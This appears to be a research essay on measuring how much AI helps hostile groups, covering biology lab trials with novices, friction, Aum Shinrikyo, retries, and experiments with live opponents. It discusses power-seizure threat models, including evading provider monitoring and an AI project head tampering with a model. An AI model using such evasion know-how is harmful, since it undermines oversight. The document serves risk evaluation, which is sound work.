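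The organisers could also let the opponent see part of the AI arm's chat logs after a delay, to simulate a provider that monitors its users. The opponent should then have similar access to the control arm's web searches and messages, since people without AI leave records too. The organisers could close some teams' AI accounts halfway through, to show how much of those teams' ability had depended on AI. Decoys and false information could be the same for both arms.

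Experiments could also require a team to spend time or accept some risk of exposure to confirm an AI's claim. Most either tell participants whether a step worked or let them find out without delay or risk. Researchers could then report the gap between what a team believes it has achieved and what it has actually achieved as a separate result. GTG-1002 and ARTEX both suggest that this gap can be large.

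The most useful overall score would be the share of runs in which a team completes the task before it is detected. Suppose that, without detection, teams with AI complete the task in 60 per cent of runs and teams without it in 40 per cent, an uplift of 20 points. If the opponent detects half of the otherwise successful AI teams before they finish, but only a tenth of the otherwise successful teams without AI, the success rates fall to 30 and 36 per cent, and the uplift becomes minus 6 points. Researchers should still report completion and detection separately, because a change in monitoring would affect detection but not completion.

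The experiment couldn't reproduce every effect of secrecy. Participants won't fear prison, and learning from a random draw that a specialist has talked isn't the same as being betrayed by a friend. The organisers would also have to choose the leak and detection rates, so they couldn't learn the real rates from the experiment. But they could measure how many contacts, recorded requests and unchecked claims each arm needs to finish the work. Anyone with an estimate of the real rates could then apply it to those counts, using different rates for an insider whose company never reads its logs and an outside group that the police are already watching.

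## Physical work, logistics and friction

A group that keeps its secret can still fail because a delivery comes late, a machine breaks down or nobody has the skill for the next step. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called such troubles friction in *On War*, which his widow published in 1832. He illustrated it with a traveller who expects to finish the day's journey in four or five hours. At the next station there are no fresh horses, or only poor ones. Then the road gets worse, night falls, and the traveller is glad to find any bed. These setbacks are ordinary, but together they ruin the plan, and nobody could have listed them in advance.

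Clausewitz thought armies suffer more from friction than travellers do, because an army consists of many people and any one of them can cause a delay. Weather adds to the friction, as when fog keeps a report from reaching the commander. He thought only experience would reduce friction much. He also considered friction roughly what separates real war from "war on paper", and the plans that RAND's cells wrote can fairly be described as war on paper too.

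Researchers can't measure friction as one quantity, but they can count many of its parts, such as days lost to waiting, breakdowns, orders that never arrive and misunderstood instructions. The hardest part to count is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. An experiment can test for this kind of skill by counting how many of the people with a workable plan can carry it out.

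### Why better advice may not help

In the ten-stage example, AI produced far fewer extra successes when it helped at only five stages. If those five are the planning stages, experts who grade plans will see a larger improvement than there is in the results.

Good advice doesn't make a plan easier to carry out when the obstacle is something other than a lack of information. A plan may correctly call for a spare part, but the supplier still has to deliver it. Living cells grow at their own pace however well someone understands them. An adviser who can't see the workbench also depends on what the user reports, and a novice often doesn't know which details are important. Even when plans are judged only on paper, good instructions don't always make success likely. In the Amazon-led study of weapons plans, Gupta and colleagues found expert-level instructions in all four domains but confirmed material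 uplift in only one.

Advice can also reduce friction, for instance by prompting a group to order materials early or helping it understand why an attempt failed. The best evidence on whether this happens often enough to matter comes from comparing biology tasks done on a computer with biology work done in a laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had technical training and did programming or design tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it throughout. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could consult several of the leading models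 of mid-2025.

AI raised the novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. It multiplied their odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87. On one test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without it scored 5 per cent, and experts with only the internet scored 22 per cent.

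AI gave no gain on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long design exercise in virology. Participants averaged 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped participants find the literature, but everyone had already been given the most important published paper. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, though, people gain less from AI when they already have the right document.

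Overconfidence is another reason to doubt that the full gain would carry over to physical work. When people with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people without AI. A confident mistake in a laboratory can waste a week rather than just lose a mark on a test. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question.

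### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public test of that step is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation that studies AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Everyone could use the internet and a fully equipped laboratory. The 77 people in the AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology.

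Participants worked alone. They had safety training but no lessons in laboratory technique, and they had to work out which stockroom items they needed. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that researchers use as a harmless stand-in. Together they modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

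The AI arm did better on several smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, they also combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

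### What four successes and five can show

If two more people in the AI arm had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent and AI would have seemed slightly helpful, so the trial is not evidence that AI made novices worse. Nor does it show that AI was useless, since a ratio of 2.62 would mean a rise from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, which would worry governments. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

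The trial is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in the on-screen study. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, about 17 people in the AI arm would have finished instead of four. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but bad luck is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

The estimate of 1.4 is for a single typical task. For the core sequence, the same model puts the ratio at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task estimate would wrongly predict almost 2.9. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had committed to beforehand. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but no benefit is still possible.

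Most specialists had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, to predict the result. The median prediction was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. Friction may be hard to foresee even for people who deal with it every day, perhaps because they no longer notice the skills they use to overcome it. This is a reason to distrust studies in which experts estimate from a written plan whether it would work.

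### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

AI's effect may have been small because the obstacle was tacit knowledge. Participants in both arms rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may be a better way than reading to learn skills such as judging the health of cells. Over the weeks, participants in the AI arm also came to see AI as less useful, while those in the control arm became more confident that it would have helped them.

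The other explanation is that the AI was often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A reanalysis from November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, helps to separate the two. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' knowledge of biology. They concentrated on the DNA task, which starts with a choice that people can make entirely at a computer. Sixty people in the AI arm ordered materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a choice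 and a method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded.

The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore about 41 per cent, twice the rate among all 60. If better advice had given everyone a workable plan and the same share had carried it out, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This probably overstates the gain, since the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Both explanations seem partly right, since correct advice might have doubled the number of successes at this task, but most people would still have failed. The counts cover only the AI arm, however, so they don't show how far ahead of the control arm better advice would have put it.

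The trial included some kinds of friction and left out others.

| Kind of friction | What researchers can count | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days until a task succeeds | About six fewer with AI for growing cells, no clear difference elsewhere |
| Failed equipment | Breakdowns, and the hours each one costs | Everyone had working equipment but no lessons in using it |
| Missing supplies | Orders that come late, wrong or not at all | The stockroom had what people needed; AI users placed their first orders sooner but got them right no more often |
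| Miscommunication | Instructions that someone carries out wrongly | None between colleagues, since everyone worked alone |
| Tacit knowledge | Failures by people with a workable plan | 17 of 29 AI users in the DNA task, by Rodriguez and colleagues' count |

Hong and colleagues deliberately left obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial, and they warn against concluding that participants could have done either. A real group would find the whole task harder than the trial, but AI could help it more or less than it helped the participants. Finding suppliers and comparing substitutes is mostly reading and writing, which AI does well. But if the main obstacle is that suppliers refuse to sell to strangers, knowing more about their catalogues won't help much.

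### A small pilot and the missing 2026 trial

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, weakly suggests some benefit from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the three-day task. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, but a laboratory test confirmed the protein for only three and two of them, respectively. A gap of one person between two groups of five is almost no evidence about the size of an effect. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which removed some of the friction the pilot might have measured.

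The Los Alamos researchers recommend that later studies add friction on purpose, through time limits, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. This is a good idea, but they say they want to create problems that people without AI would find hard to diagnose. An experiment with only such problems would favour AI. It would be fairer to draw the faults at random from a record of what goes wrong in real laboratories, including faults that no advice can fix.

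Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues say that these models no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial could find more uplift. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters were more cautious. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7 per cent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. They may have overcorrected after guessing far too high the first time, and they answered before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the 2025 results.

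Evidence of this kind will probably always lag behind the technology. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Novices working alone are an extreme case, and a group with money could hire trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had great wealth, its own buildings, thousands of followers and several members with university training in science. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about twenty people. But the factory it built to produce sarin by the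 tonne never worked as planned.

Richard Danzig and colleagues reconstructed both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly from interviews with imprisoned former members. They describe repeated accidents and a hierarchy that made ambitious projects easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and judged them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compares the sect with several state programmes. She argues that the decisive knowledge belongs to teams that have worked together for a long time, and that a programme can't acquire it by buying equipment or recruiting individual scientists. Bad management and secrecy keep such teams from forming.

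AI could have given Aum's scientists some of the knowledge they lacked, and it might have shown them that a product was worthless, but it could hardly have made their leader welcome bad news or stopped the factory's equipment from leaking. The case supports the view that friction can defeat a group with plenty of resources and technical advice. It is only one case, though, and in the chemical programme friction made the attacks less deadly without preventing them.

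### Cameras, contractors and robots

The strongest reply to the laboratory evidence is that AI need not be limited to text advice. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded part of the barrier that tacit knowledge poses to making biological weapons. The popularity of YouTube in the 2025 trial fits their view. AI that watches through a camera could erode the barrier further, because the novice wouldn't have to describe the problem.

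Early evidence on using images, video and voice to get AI help with laboratory work is discouraging. Sixty per cent of the AI arm in Hong and colleagues' trial uploaded images, but people who uploaded more did no better at growing cells, perhaps because those in the most trouble took the most pictures. Researchers at Los Alamos first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that didn't exist. Those tools are now old. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted hands-free spoken help, diagrams that stayed on a screen, and an assistant that mostly kept quiet but interrupted them before a critical error. Neither laboratory experiment tested anything like that.

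A group could also use AI to find and direct people who already have the skill. The 2025 trial prevented this by blocking email and messaging and forbidding participants to post in forums. A contractor would bring the tacit knowledge that novices lack, and AI would handle the searching, writing and scheduling, which it does well. Uplift might then be closer to the screen result than the laboratory one. But the contractor would also be a new witness, and involving one would introduce miscommunication that a lone worker avoids. A contractor who doesn't know what the work is for can't tell which departures from the instructions matter.

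Machines would avoid both problems, but current ones are limited. According to the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), laboratories offer some of the clearest cases of AI acting on the physical world, because the instruments and procedures are already in place. The survey also cites a 2025 study in which being good at answering scientific questions did not reliably make AI systems competent in the laboratory. The robot model in *LabVLA* (2026) can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation, but its developers expect such a system to need considerable work before it is ready for a real laboratory.

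*Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which an AI agent practises in a simulated copy of a laboratory and on a real robot, then revises its methods based on the results. Clausewitz thought only experience reduced friction, and this practice would give the AI some. An outside group would still have to buy, install and repair the robot, so part of the friction would move from doing the work to maintaining the machine. The head of an AI project, by contrast, might already have such a laboratory in the same building.

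### Officials who already command the logistics

A general or head of state has little use for a chatbot that teaches laboratory technique, because the state already employs engineers, drivers and technicians and owns warehouses. The failure of lone novices in 2025 is therefore no reassurance about such leaders, who can order others to provide the skills and supplies the novices lacked.

Officials still face friction, since Clausewitz was writing about commanders with whole armies at their disposal. Their main trouble is that an order passes through many people, who may misread it, receive it late or find that it contradicts another. AI could plausibly help a great deal by tracking units and supplies and by catching contradictions before an order goes out. It could also send the same believable mistake to every unit at once. The experiments with novices can't show which effect is larger,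 because nobody in them had subordinates. To find out, researchers would need to study teams whose orders other people carry out, and count how many orders arrive late or go wrong with and without AI.

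## Changing conditions and attempts that cannot be repeated

Three kinds of change could make an uplift result misleading. The situation can change during an operation, so an order that reaches every unit on time can still be wrong. Opponents can learn from one operation before the next begins, and AI models and their users can improve after a study ends. Most uplift experiments leave out all three because they set a fixed task and test only the models available at the time.

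### Replanning as the situation shifts

AI's speed at redrafting plans helps most when the situation changes too fast for a team without AI to keep up, but slowly enough for a team with AI to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs six hours to revise its plan without AI and one hour with it. If the situation changes once a week, both teams have a current plan nearly all the time. If it changes every four hours, the team without AI never has one, while the team with AI has one for three hours out of every four. If it changes every half hour, neither team ever does. An experiment in which the situation never changes would miss a large advantage in the four-hour case and very little in the other two.

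Shifting conditions could also reduce uplift. People in a crisis may not notice a change or have time to describe it to an AI adviser. Frequent revisions to a plan can add friction, because people who receive three versions in a day may follow different ones.

### AI on messier tasks

The nearest evidence comes from AI working alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time. They acknowledged that their 170 tasks were tidier than real work. The environment rarely changed unless the AI acted, very few tasks penalized a single mistake, and none involved other autonomous agents.

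To see how much this mattered, they rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, giving a task one point for each factor it had. Six of these factors also describe a contested operation.

| Factor | A task scored the point if |
|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | Things that mattered changed even when the AI did nothing |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak practitioner had more than a 20 per cent chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work |
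| Not easily resettable | Returning to the starting state was difficult |
| Real-time coordination | The AI had to coordinate with other agents or services, or manage several processes at once |
| Exploited weaknesses | A competing agent or program would take advantage of poor choices |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It was hard to tell whether the AI's own actions had caused an effect |

Each extra point of messiness was associated with an AI success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Length is measured by how long people take, so this compares tasks that take people equally long and suggests that messiness hampers AI more than people. If so, uplift might shrink as conditions get messier. But Kwa and colleagues based the times on people who succeeded. If irreversible mistakes make half the people fail without slowing the others, the recorded time doesn't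 change, and the comparison misses the harm to people.

The result is also little guide to the effect of any one factor, because the score combines all 16, including some with no special connection to opposition, such as whether a program can grade the answer. Tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. An attempt to seize power would presumably score at least as high, which is outside the range of the data. The researchers had also picked factors that they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the relationship may be weaker for later models.

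The analysis assumed that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Messier tasks tended to be longer, so an error in that assumption could look like an effect of messiness. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere.

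Messiness seems to hold AI back at any given time, but it has not stopped AI from improving. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier group. Models also became better at recovering from errors. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than those the GPT-4 model failed.

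Messiness can even help AI. In one task, the researchers gave files and folders meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original question used a slightly wrong name for a document, and o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed. With the vaguer question, it searched more widely. This was only one task, but it shows that conditions which confuse people don't always confuse AI in the same way.

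### One attempt or ten

Tests of AI often allow several attempts and start each one afresh. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.30, which matches GPT-5.5's record on AISI's simulated company network. If a group can make ten independent attempts and loses nothing by failing, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Now suppose that each failure has an even chance of ending the operation, for example because the police arrest the group. The group either succeeds at once, with probability 0.30, or fails but survives, with probability 0.7 × 0.5, and is back where it started. If $P$ is its chance of succeeding eventually, then

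$$P = 0.30 + (0.7 \times 0.5)\,P \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{0.30}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

A group that gets only one attempt has a 0.30 chance of succeeding. The same ability therefore produces a success rate of 0.97, 0.46 or 0.30, depending on what happens after a failed attempt.

The figure of 0.97 also requires the attempts to be independent. If three groups in ten have the necessary skill and the rest never will, the success rate after ten attempts is still 0.30.

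Restarting without penalty raises success rates with and without AI, so its effect on uplift is less obvious. In this table, AI doubles the chance of success per attempt from 0.15 to 0.30.

| Cost of failure (all numbers invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with ten attempts | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| An even chance that the operation ends | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1.77 |
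| The operation always ends | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.00 |

On an easier task, ten attempts without penalty bring both groups close to a 100% success rate, which hides most of the ratio between their chances of success per attempt. On a harder task, ten attempts exaggerate the difference between the groups. If AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.01 to 0.03, the difference grows from 0.02 with one attempt to 0.17 with ten.

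AI could also change how likely a failure is to end the operation. If teams using AI attract more attention when they fail, and that raises the likelihood from 50 to 80 per cent, their chance of success drops from 0.46 to 0.35 and the ratio falls from 1.77 to 1.34. AI that helped a team recognise trouble early and withdraw would have the opposite effect.

A group with only one attempt needs AI that is reliable as well as capable. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models completed 80 per cent of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. They had too few tasks to measure higher levels of reliability, such as 95 per cent, with any confidence. A ten-stage project needs that kind of reliability, since a 95 per cent chance of success at each stage gives only about a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten.

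### Cheap retries against many targets

Some operations are easy to retry. A hacking group that fails against one company can try another, and GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. AI may help such a group mainly by increasing the number of attempts. Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance of success against any one target, with or without AI. Its chance of at least one success is 18 per cent if it can try 10 targets, and 45 per cent if AI lets it try 30. An experiment that gave every team one target would show no uplift.

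A seizure of power would probably include some stages that can be retried and some that can't. An outside group might send deceptive messages to hundreds of accounts and need only one reply. The head of an AI project might tamper with a model, find that the change hadn't worked and quietly try again. But a general who orders troops into the capital is unlikely to get a second chance if they refuse. Experiments that let teams restart without penalty are therefore a better guide to the preparations than to the final step.

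### What opponents learn between operations

Even attempts that are easy to repeat become harder if the targets warn one another. An organisation that detects an intrusion can repair the weakness and tell others about it, so the thirtieth target may be harder to breach than the first. Opponents can also study an operation after it ends and prepare for the next group.

Whether this reduces uplift depends on what they learn. Stricter checks on everyone do not necessarily reduce it, as the contest example showed. But an AI provider that learns to recognise a pattern of requests gets better only at stopping groups that use its model, so uplift falls. The first groups to use a new AI capability may therefore gain more from it than later groups.

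Plotters also learn, but probably less than governments do. Governments keep records of failed plots, while the people who could best explain the failure to other plotters may be in prison. AI could narrow this gap by drawing on published accounts of earlier attempts. But an opponent's latest changes are the least likely to appear in those accounts, so the AI's advice could suit the previous operation better than the next.

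### Software developers in 2025 and 2026

Better models and more practised users should generally raise uplift. The best-known example is from software, where METR ran a randomised study with a surprising result and then repeated the study with newer tools.

For the original study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, while economists had predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

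Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers faster, by 56 per cent in one case. The real projects were large, with strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. These realistic conditions may plausibly have reduced uplift, but the studies also used different people and tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so they should have been no slower on those tasks if they had judged correctly when it would help. They were slower, yet even afterwards they believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster. If plotters misjudge AI in the same way, they could keep relying on it after conditions change and it stops helping.

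A change of situation could also increase the benefit of AI by making experience less valuable. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, and that AI's results were roughly in line with the contractors' times. An official whose usual procedures have just stopped working may be more like a contractor than a maintainer, and so have more to gain from AI.

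METR began its second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the ten developers who returned from the first study now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup.

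The true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The study lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Becker and colleagues think AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

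METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These figures agree with the experiments in direction, but the developers' mistake in 2025 is a good reason to distrust their size.

### How improvement changes the comparison

Misuse studies may soon have the same difficulty recruiting a control arm. If only people who dislike AI agree to work without it, the two arms no longer represent ordinary users. People who depend on AI may also get worse at working without it. Uplift would then rise even if AI had stopped improving, because the control arm would perform worse.

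One solution is to compare a new model with an older one. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly gave people either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make the same program run faster. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Everyone had AI, and nobody could choose an easier task. But the pilot covered only one task, was reported in a lightly reviewed research note, and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

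Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large total change. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Five successive improvements of 20 per cent may each look minor, but together they multiply performance by about 2.5.

Better models don't always improve the final result as much as they speed up the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and in which a larger share of changes was sent back. A group of plotters could have the same problem if AI drafted plans faster than its few trusted members could check them.

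### Telling when a result has expired

How soon a result goes out of date depends partly on how fast AI improves, and estimates of that speed have changed quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, though uplift may not grow as fast.

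The AI can also change during a study. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Another complained that published accounts often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth. Without these details, later readers can't tell which parts of a result still apply.

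| What a study should report | A sign that the result has expired |
|---|---|
| Dates, exact model version, tools, safeguards and computing budget | A newer version, or the same one with a larger budget, completes steps that defeated the AI arm |
| Participants' practice with AI | Likely users now have much more practice |
| What the control arm could use | Ordinary software now includes AI that the control arm lacked |
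| The number of attempts and the cost of failing | Real groups can now retry a step that the study allowed only once, or the reverse |
| The defences that teams faced | Opponents have changed their methods |
| Results for each stage | A stage that held both arms back no longer does |

The computing budget matters because the same model can do much more with a larger one. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on its shorter cyber tasks to compare them over time. On its simulated networks it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it expected that more would have improved results further.

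Repeating a whole study for every new model would cost too much, because each repeat needs new participants. Researchers could instead keep some of the original tasks secret and give them to each new model working alone. If a model solved problems that the study's participants had failed to solve with AI, a null result from the study would no longer be reassuring. Even if the model failed, the null result could be out of date, because users may have become more skilled and opponents may have changed their defences.

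## Designing an uplift experiment with a live opponent

Giving old tasks to a new model takes few resources, but it can't show how the model's users would fare against opponents who respond to what they do. An experiment that could show this needs teams with AI and teams without it, with some of each facing a live opponent and the rest facing none, which makes four groups, or cells. Experimenters should assign teams to these cells at random.

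A surprise party would make a suitable task, since it takes secrecy, logistics and good timing but harms no one. Suppose three organisers have two days to arrange one in a large conference centre. At five o'clock on the second day, at least 25 of the 30 guests must be in one room with food, music and a speaker. Three wardens, who run the centre's booking desk, try to find out where and when the party will be and stop it. In the cells without an opponent, research staff run the same desk but don't look for the party.

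Political scientists already run similar experiments. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend wargames for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. Tecott (2022) summarises their definition in *Article Review 157*. A wargame has human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. It need not involve a war, so the party qualifies. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider think wargames resemble real decisions more closely than surveys do, partly because players respond to one another and face the consequences of their choices. Tecott replies that wargames may still not be realistic enough, even if they are more realistic than surveys.

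### What the four cells show

This table gives invented results for the party.

| Parties that succeed (invented) | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Live opponent | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Loss due to the opponent | 30 points | 45 points | |

Each of the top two rows shows the uplift under one condition, and each column shows the harm the wardens do to one kind of team. The interaction, which is the change in uplift caused by opposition, is 5 − 20 = −15 points. The columns give the same result, because teams with AI lose 15 points more to the wardens than teams without it. The ratio also falls, from 1.33 to 1.17.

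If the researchers ran only the games with wardens, they would find an uplift of 5 points but could not tell whether opposition had changed it. The uplift without wardens might have been 20 points, 5 points or nothing. They could borrow a figure from another team's experiment without opponents, but it would have used different people, tasks and models.

Even researchers who run all four cells can go wrong by testing each row separately. Suppose the uplift is 0.8 standard deviations without wardens and 0.6 with them, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.4. The difference between the two uplifts (the interaction) is only 0.2, with a standard error of 0.57 and a p-value of about 0.7, so there is little evidence that opposition changes the uplift. But the separate tests give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.13, from which researchers might wrongly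 conclude that AI helps in calm conditions but not under opposition. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons why so many studies of interactions have appeared to succeed. Kelly and colleagues tell researchers to test the interaction itself.

The researchers also have to decide what "no opponent" means. If organisers without wardens needn't hide anything, the experiment measures the combined effect of secrecy and opposition, which is the right comparison for finding out how misleading existing calm experiments are. If every team has to keep the party secret but only some have wardens looking for it, the experiment isolates the effect of the wardens. The rest of the example uses the same secrecy rules in all four cells.

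Expecting an opponent may also matter. In the Tularosa study, some professionals blamed deception that wasn't there. To exclude such effects, researchers could tell every team that wardens might be searching, though the warning would put some pressure on teams in the calm cells.

### Setting up the opponent

The wardens' skill largely determines whether the experiment can detect uplift. Venue managers or event security staff would be better wardens than students because they can recognize an odd booking. The researchers should then run a pilot and adjust the number of wardens or their hours until perhaps a third to a half of the teams without AI succeed. Kelly and colleagues recommend piloting to catch floor and ceiling effects.

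But they must not tune the wardens separately for each arm. If they strengthened the wardens facing AI teams until those teams also succeeded a third of the time, they would remove the uplift they were trying to measure.

The wardens should start with the same information a real opponent would have. Here they know that someone will hold a party within two days, but not who, and they can see bookings and deliveries. Nobody tells them which organisers have AI. The researchers should let them guess from clues such as a burst of polished emails to suppliers, because a real investigator could notice the same thing.

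The wardens' authority needs limits too. They can question guests, inspect rooms and cancel a booking if they have some evidence. The centre also has 40 ordinary bookings, and the wardens lose points for each one they delay or cancel. Without this penalty, they could win every game by closing the building. The AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* won on one network in a similar way, by making every server unreachable.

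Whether the wardens should have AI depends on what the researchers want to know. Withholding it from them suits a scenario in which a few people keep the best AI to themselves. If all the wardens have AI, the experiment measures what AI adds to a team whose opponents already use it. Researchers who want both answers could also randomise the wardens' access to AI, but that would double the number of cells from four to eight.

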